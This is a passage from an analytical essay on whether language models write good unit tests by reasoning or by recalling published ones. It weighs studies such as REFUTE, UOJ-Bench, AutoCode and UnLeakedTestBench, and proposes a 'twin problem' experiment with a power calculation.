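In the first row, the odds become 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 to 1, which is a probability of 53%. The test may be excellent, but the observer has learned almost nothing about whether it came from reasoning or recall, because recall would probably have produced one just as good.

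The table leaves out other causes of failure, which make a bad test of a familiar problem less informative than it seems. If a fifth of all tests fail to run, however the model came up with them, the rate of bad tests rises to 28% for reasoning and 36% for recall. The probability of reasoning after a bad test is then 44% instead of 33%.

Ten good tests of the same kind may be little stronger evidence than one, because a model that remembers a good checklist will tend to get all ten right. If the tests were independent of each other, they would give odds of 1.125^10, or about 3.2 to 1.

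A twin problem is more informative because the remembered answer is wrong, so recall is less likely to produce a good test. This works only if the twin's rule is new. If somebody had already published the rule and recall therefore succeeded half the time, a good test would raise the probability of reasoning to only 58%. The result also depends on the starting probability. Even with a new rule, someone who initially gives reasoning a 20% chance should raise that to 64% after a good test, not 87.5%.

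### Do counterexamples test understanding?

A counterexample to a specific faulty program might be better evidence of reasoning than an ordinary test, because a general checklist may not contain it. Sinha and colleagues argue that finding one requires a deep understanding of the problem. Codeforces doesn't publish the full inputs that break programs in non-trivial cases, so a model can't look them up. Their benchmark, REFUTE, also leaves out programs that random inputs break easily. Both make success without understanding less likely.

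In the same study, the models' success at breaking programs did not clearly depend on the problem's difficulty, the skill of the program's author or the number of tests the program had passed. These factors usually predict whether a model can solve a problem, so breaking programs may be an ability partly separate from solving problems. However, the models succeeded so rarely that a moderate trend would have been hard to see.

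Xu and colleagues base a different argument on dates. They compared the results of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-OSS-120B by year on the problems rated hard in UOJ-Bench. The models solved fewer of the more recent problems, but their success at breaking and repairing faulty programs stayed roughly level. Xu and colleagues infer that the models partly remember solutions to older problems, whereas breaking and repairing programs depend more on reasoning. They add that the site keeps its test inputs private, and that a copy of its public pages would not neatly pair each faulty program with its repair.

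This is reasonable evidence that the models did not recite most of the counterexamples. It is weaker evidence of synthesis, because programmers still make the same common mistakes they made ten years ago, such as forgetting to reset variables or letting numbers overflow. A model that had learned a checklist of such mistakes would break old and new programs equally often.

Another result from the same study supports this alternative. Gemini attempted both tasks on 216 faulty programs:

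| | Repaired | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 62 | 37 |
| Not broken | 42 | 75 |

Xu and colleagues suspect that pattern-matching explains how Gemini repaired 42 programs for which it could not find a failing input. In C++, for example, the remainder of a negative number can be negative, so many programmers automatically replace `(a - b) % m` with `(a - b + m) % m`. A model can copy this habit without finding an input for which `a` is smaller than `b`. But Xu and colleagues also attribute stable results over time on two tasks, one of which is repair, to reasoning. If pattern-matching can explain many repairs, stable results don't rule it out.

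The 42 cases are ambiguous too. A model may understand a fault but have trouble building an input that reaches it. Luck also affects the results, because the model had only one attempt at each task.

The dates also leave doubt about whether the model had seen a problem before. Xu and colleagues sorted the results by when the problem appeared or when a user submitted the faulty program. A program from 2025 may be an attempt at a problem from 2015, which the model may know well. That knowledge would help, since Gemini found counterexamples about twice as often when it could solve the problem itself. The site also shows users' hacks to its community, so some of these counterexamples may have reached the training data even though the official test files are private.

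The samples are also small. The study's percentages imply that UOJ-Bench has 226 problems at this difficulty level. If they were spread evenly over ten years, each year would have about 23, and a yearly success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The newer problems may also have been harder than older ones at the same level.

A good test can also come from search. In one version of the REFUTE experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models the correct solution and had them search for inputs on which its output differed from the faulty program's. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 2.4% with a plain prompt to 15.1%, higher than o3-mini's best result, although DeepSeek-V3 could solve far fewer of the problems. It still had to read the faulty program and design a useful input generator, but much of the work was trying inputs until one succeeded.

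The best counterexamples for this purpose depend on a detail specific to one program. The division by a multiple of 998,244,353 described earlier is one example, because a general checklist or random search is unlikely to produce an input that triggers it.

### Good test suites from a model that can't solve the problem

AutoCode, the system that builds contest test suites, provides a different kind of evidence because it also creates new problems. Zhou and colleagues gave the model a random Codeforces problem rated below 2200 and prompted it to add, remove or change some conditions. The model wrote the new statement, an efficient solution and a slow but simple one. The system accepted the problem only if both solutions gave consistent answers on all the generated tests. This check raised the share of efficient solutions that were correct from 86% to 94%.

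Expert programmers judged 23% of the accepted problems to be novel or creative, and 3.2% to be good enough for the top international contests. Most of the others used known techniques in familiar settings. About 4.2% of the problems had a solution that the model could not find.

One of these is about a city whose road network has no loops. Two restaurant chains want to open as many restaurants as possible in total, with at least one for each chain and at most one at each junction. Neighbouring junctions can't have restaurants from different chains, and junctions two roads apart can't have restaurants from the same chain. The model's statement includes an example with five junctions in a row and says that the best total is three. That is wrong. If R and B stand for the two chains and a dash for an empty junction, this layout obeys every rule and has four restaurants:

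```text
R R - B B
```

The model invented a well-defined problem but gave the wrong expected output for one of its smallest cases. Used as a unit test, this example would reject a correct program.

A system can therefore build nearly complete test suites even though its model can't solve every problem it invents. AutoCode finds its inputs largely by search and takes the answers from a reference solution, so a good suite is evidence that this process works, but weak evidence of how well the model understands the algorithm.

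Recombining known ideas isn't strong evidence of mere recall either. Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight human problem setters, and all of them said they often start from an existing problem. The models seem to differ from human setters in relying more on technical knowledge and complicated implementation, and less on a clever observation.

Asking a model whether its work is original doesn't help much. When OpenAI's o3 judged the novelty of the invented problems, its judgements had a correlation of only 0.11 with those of human experts. On quality, the correlation was 0.07. o3 and GPT-4o agreed closely with each other on quality, but they may have the same poor standard.

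### Functions with and without public tests

If models recall published tests, they should do better on functions whose tests are public. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*. They selected Python functions with many branches from The Stack v2 and searched the same corpus for their tests, using text patterns such as `def test_func_name` or `assert func_name`. They found no match for 3,909 functions, which became UnLeakedTestBench. A comparison set of 18,169 functions, PreLeakedTestBench, includes those with a match.

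Twelve open models with 1.3 to 33 billion weights wrote five tests for each function. They wrote one test at a time, and each new prompt included the earlier tests and a request for a different one. The table gives average percentages.

| Measure | No public tests found | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage, first test | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| Branch coverage, five tests | 30.2 | 40.1 |
| Line coverage, first test | 36.2 | 39.6 |
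| Line coverage, five tests | 45.1 | 55.1 |

According to the paper's description of its method, the comparison set also contains the 3,909 functions without public tests. If so, the functions with public tests had an average branch coverage of about 43%, and the true gap is closer to 13 points than 10.

Other figures in the paper are hard to use because they are inconsistent. The abstract gives the share of correct tests as 41.3% without public tests and 47.1% for the comparison set, while the results table gives 12.6% and 44.5%. The mutation scores for the comparison set are described as covering the 3,909 functions and 1,000 others. Either the scores or that description must be wrong, because one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, would have needed to score about 161% on those 1,000 to reach its reported average for the first test.

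Huang and colleagues say that leaked tests are "undoubtedly" the most likely cause of the coverage gap, because they collected both sets in the same way. The gap also remained when they compared functions with a similar number of paths. But functions with public tests may differ in other ways. Developers are more likely to test code that is easy to test, and widely used functions appear in more examples and documentation. The search also relied on names alone, so `parse_date` could match a test of a different function with the same name. The comparison set may therefore contain more functions with common names and conventional behaviour.

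The way the gap grows doesn't fit simple recitation very well. On an older benchmark, TestEval, the share of correct tests from DeepSeek-Coder-33B fell from 72.9% for the first test to 42.6% over twenty. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model first repeats a remembered test, then has to reason when the prompt demands a different one. If that were also happening here, public tests should help most with the first test, yet the gap in branch coverage was 2.7 points after one test and 9.9 after five. A model might have remembered several tests from the same file, or the branches may have been easier to reach. The decline on TestEval could also have occurred because the obvious tests come first, and later ones need more unusual inputs whose correct outputs are harder to work out.

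Huang and colleagues also measured the correlation between the models' test-writing and their general coding ability. It was 0.79 for functions without public tests and 0.52 for the comparison set. They take the lower figure as a sign that memory distorts the second result, but with only twelve models, the difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% intervals are about 0.40 to 0.94 and −0.08 to 0.84). A better experiment would train two copies of a model, one with the tests and one without, and compare them on the same functions.

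### Changing the program under test

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) came closer to using twin problems for unit tests in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on short public programs in Java and Python. For each model, they kept 100 programs for which every test in the model's first suite passed. They then altered the programs and had the model write new tests in a fresh session. Some alterations changed what one line did, such as replacing `range(n)` with `range(n - 1)`. Others, such as adding an empty `else` block, did not change the program's behaviour.

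| Version of the program | Tests that passed | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 76% |
| Altered, same behaviour | 79% | 69% |
| Altered, different behaviour | 66% | 61% |

More than 99% of the tests that failed on programs whose behaviour had been changed passed on the original programs, so the models had apparently written tests for the old behaviour. In one example, the original program reads a number *n* and then *n* strings, and counts the distinct ones. The altered version reads only *n* − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and 10 as the expected answer, but the altered program printed 9.

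Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on remembered programs, but GPT-5.2 may never have seen this one. The prompt contained no specification, and a program that reads a count and then one item too few looks as if it has a bug. If it did have a bug, a programmer would want this test. In the experiment on regression tests described earlier, a test counted as a success if it failed on the altered code and passed on the original. But the prompt here asked for tests that pass on the given code, so 10 was a mistake by that standard. The mistake could have come from recall, from a sensible guess about the programmer's intention, or from overlooking the `- 1`.

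The alterations that kept the same behaviour provide a rough control. They account for 21 of the 34 points lost, which leaves about 13 for the change in behaviour. Part of the 21 points may come from the selection of programs, since every program in the study had a perfect first suite and a second suite would probably have done worse even without an alteration. Some of the alterations that kept the same behaviour also added misleading comments or variable names, which could confuse a human tester as well.

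In *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (Qureshi and Jiang, 2025), StarCoder and GPT-4o wrote tests to reproduce reported bugs. Success fell by more than 60% when the researchers renamed the methods involved. On altered versions of the bugs, success rose up to threefold when the prompt included very similar examples. Both results are consistent with the models depending heavily on familiar material. However, a test that calls a method by its old name doesn't compile, so some of the fall may come from tests that never ran. Both models are also old, and stronger ones may depend less on names.

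### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would have the same assistant write both programs and tests for familiar problems and for unfamiliar versions of them. It would also measure how much running code helps the assistant.

The interval twin from the first section needs a rule that is harder to answer from recall, because both of its possible answers, merging touching intervals and keeping them separate, are already published. The new rule could be to merge touching intervals if their shared endpoint is even and keep them separate if it is odd. Neither published convention would then be right in every case.

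| Input | Usual convention | Other published convention | New twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2] and [2,3] | [1,3] | stay separate | [1,3] |
| [2,3] and [3,4] | [2,4] | stay separate | stay separate |

The correct program for the twin differs from the textbook function in its `if` statement:

```python
if result and (
    start < result[-1][1]
    or (start == result[-1][1] and start % 2 == 0)
):
```

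The experiment would have four steps:

1. Researchers write pairs of problems, each with a familiar version and a twin. Both statements give the rule in full and have a similar length and style. The researchers search for the twin's rule to make sure that nobody has published it.
2. In separate sessions, the assistant writes a program for each version and a suite of up to five tests for each version. It does everything once with code execution and once without, for a total of eight sessions per pair. It has no internet access.
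3. Hidden reference programs score the results. A program must agree with the reference on a large set of legal inputs. A test suite must accept the correct program and reject several wrong ones, including programs that follow the published conventions.
4. For each failed suite, the researchers record whether it did not run, used an illegal input, missed the edge case or expected the wrong result. They also record whether a wrong result matches the well-known answer.

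The interval twin is designed so that a recited program or test suite would always fail. When applying Bayes' rule, we can therefore set the success rate under pure recitation to zero instead of guessing it. We still wouldn't know the rate for a model that retrieves the general method and then adjusts it.

The twin is also slightly harder than the original, because its tests need both inputs in the table. To measure that difference, the researchers could add made-up problems with equally awkward rules but no famous answer. If the assistant does well on those and badly on the twins, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result.

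The number of pairs depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. McNemar's test, which Qureshi and Jiang used for a similar comparison, considers only the pairs in which the assistant succeeds on one version and fails on the other. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the familiar version succeeds, and *c* the number in which only the twin does, the test calculates:

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

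If the two versions were equally hard, a result above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For example, *b* = 40 and *c* = 12 give 784 ÷ 52, or about 15, which is strong evidence that the versions differ in difficulty.

About 50 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%, if few pairs change in the opposite direction. Detecting a ten-point fall would take 150 to 200 pairs, so 200 pairs, or 1,600 sessions, is a sensible target. Even then, a comparison of the falls in test quality and program quality would have a margin of error of about ten points. Repeating the sessions would reduce the effect of luck on each problem, but the study would still need a wide range of problems.

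The next table shows how to read the main patterns, assuming the assistant does well on the familiar versions. If it does badly on those too, the twins can't show much about recall.

| Result on the twins | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Programs and tests nearly as good | The assistant follows the new rule, though it may retrieve the general method |
| Both worse, mostly with the well-known answer | Recall overrides the stated rule |
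| Both worse, with scattered errors | The new rule is hard to understand or apply |
| Good programs, worse tests | The assistant can express the rule in code but misses edge cases or works out results badly |
| Good tests, worse programs | The assistant can judge single cases but can't build the whole solution |

The sessions with code execution help explain the failures. If running code fixes most of the bad tests, the assistant probably understood the rule but made mistakes in working out the results, which it can now copy from a program's output. But if it misread the rule, the program will contain the same misreading and the tests will stay wrong. Code execution may also help more on the twins than on the familiar versions, which would suggest the assistant already remembered the familiar answers and had less need to calculate them.

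Writing 200 good twins would take the most work. A system like AutoCode could draft them, since it already changes the conditions of known problems and checks two solutions against each other. But if 6% of its accepted solutions are wrong, about 12 of the 200 twins would have a faulty reference program, so experts would need to check them all. The researchers would also have to keep the twins private until they had tested every model they wanted to compare, because published twins could enter later models' training data.
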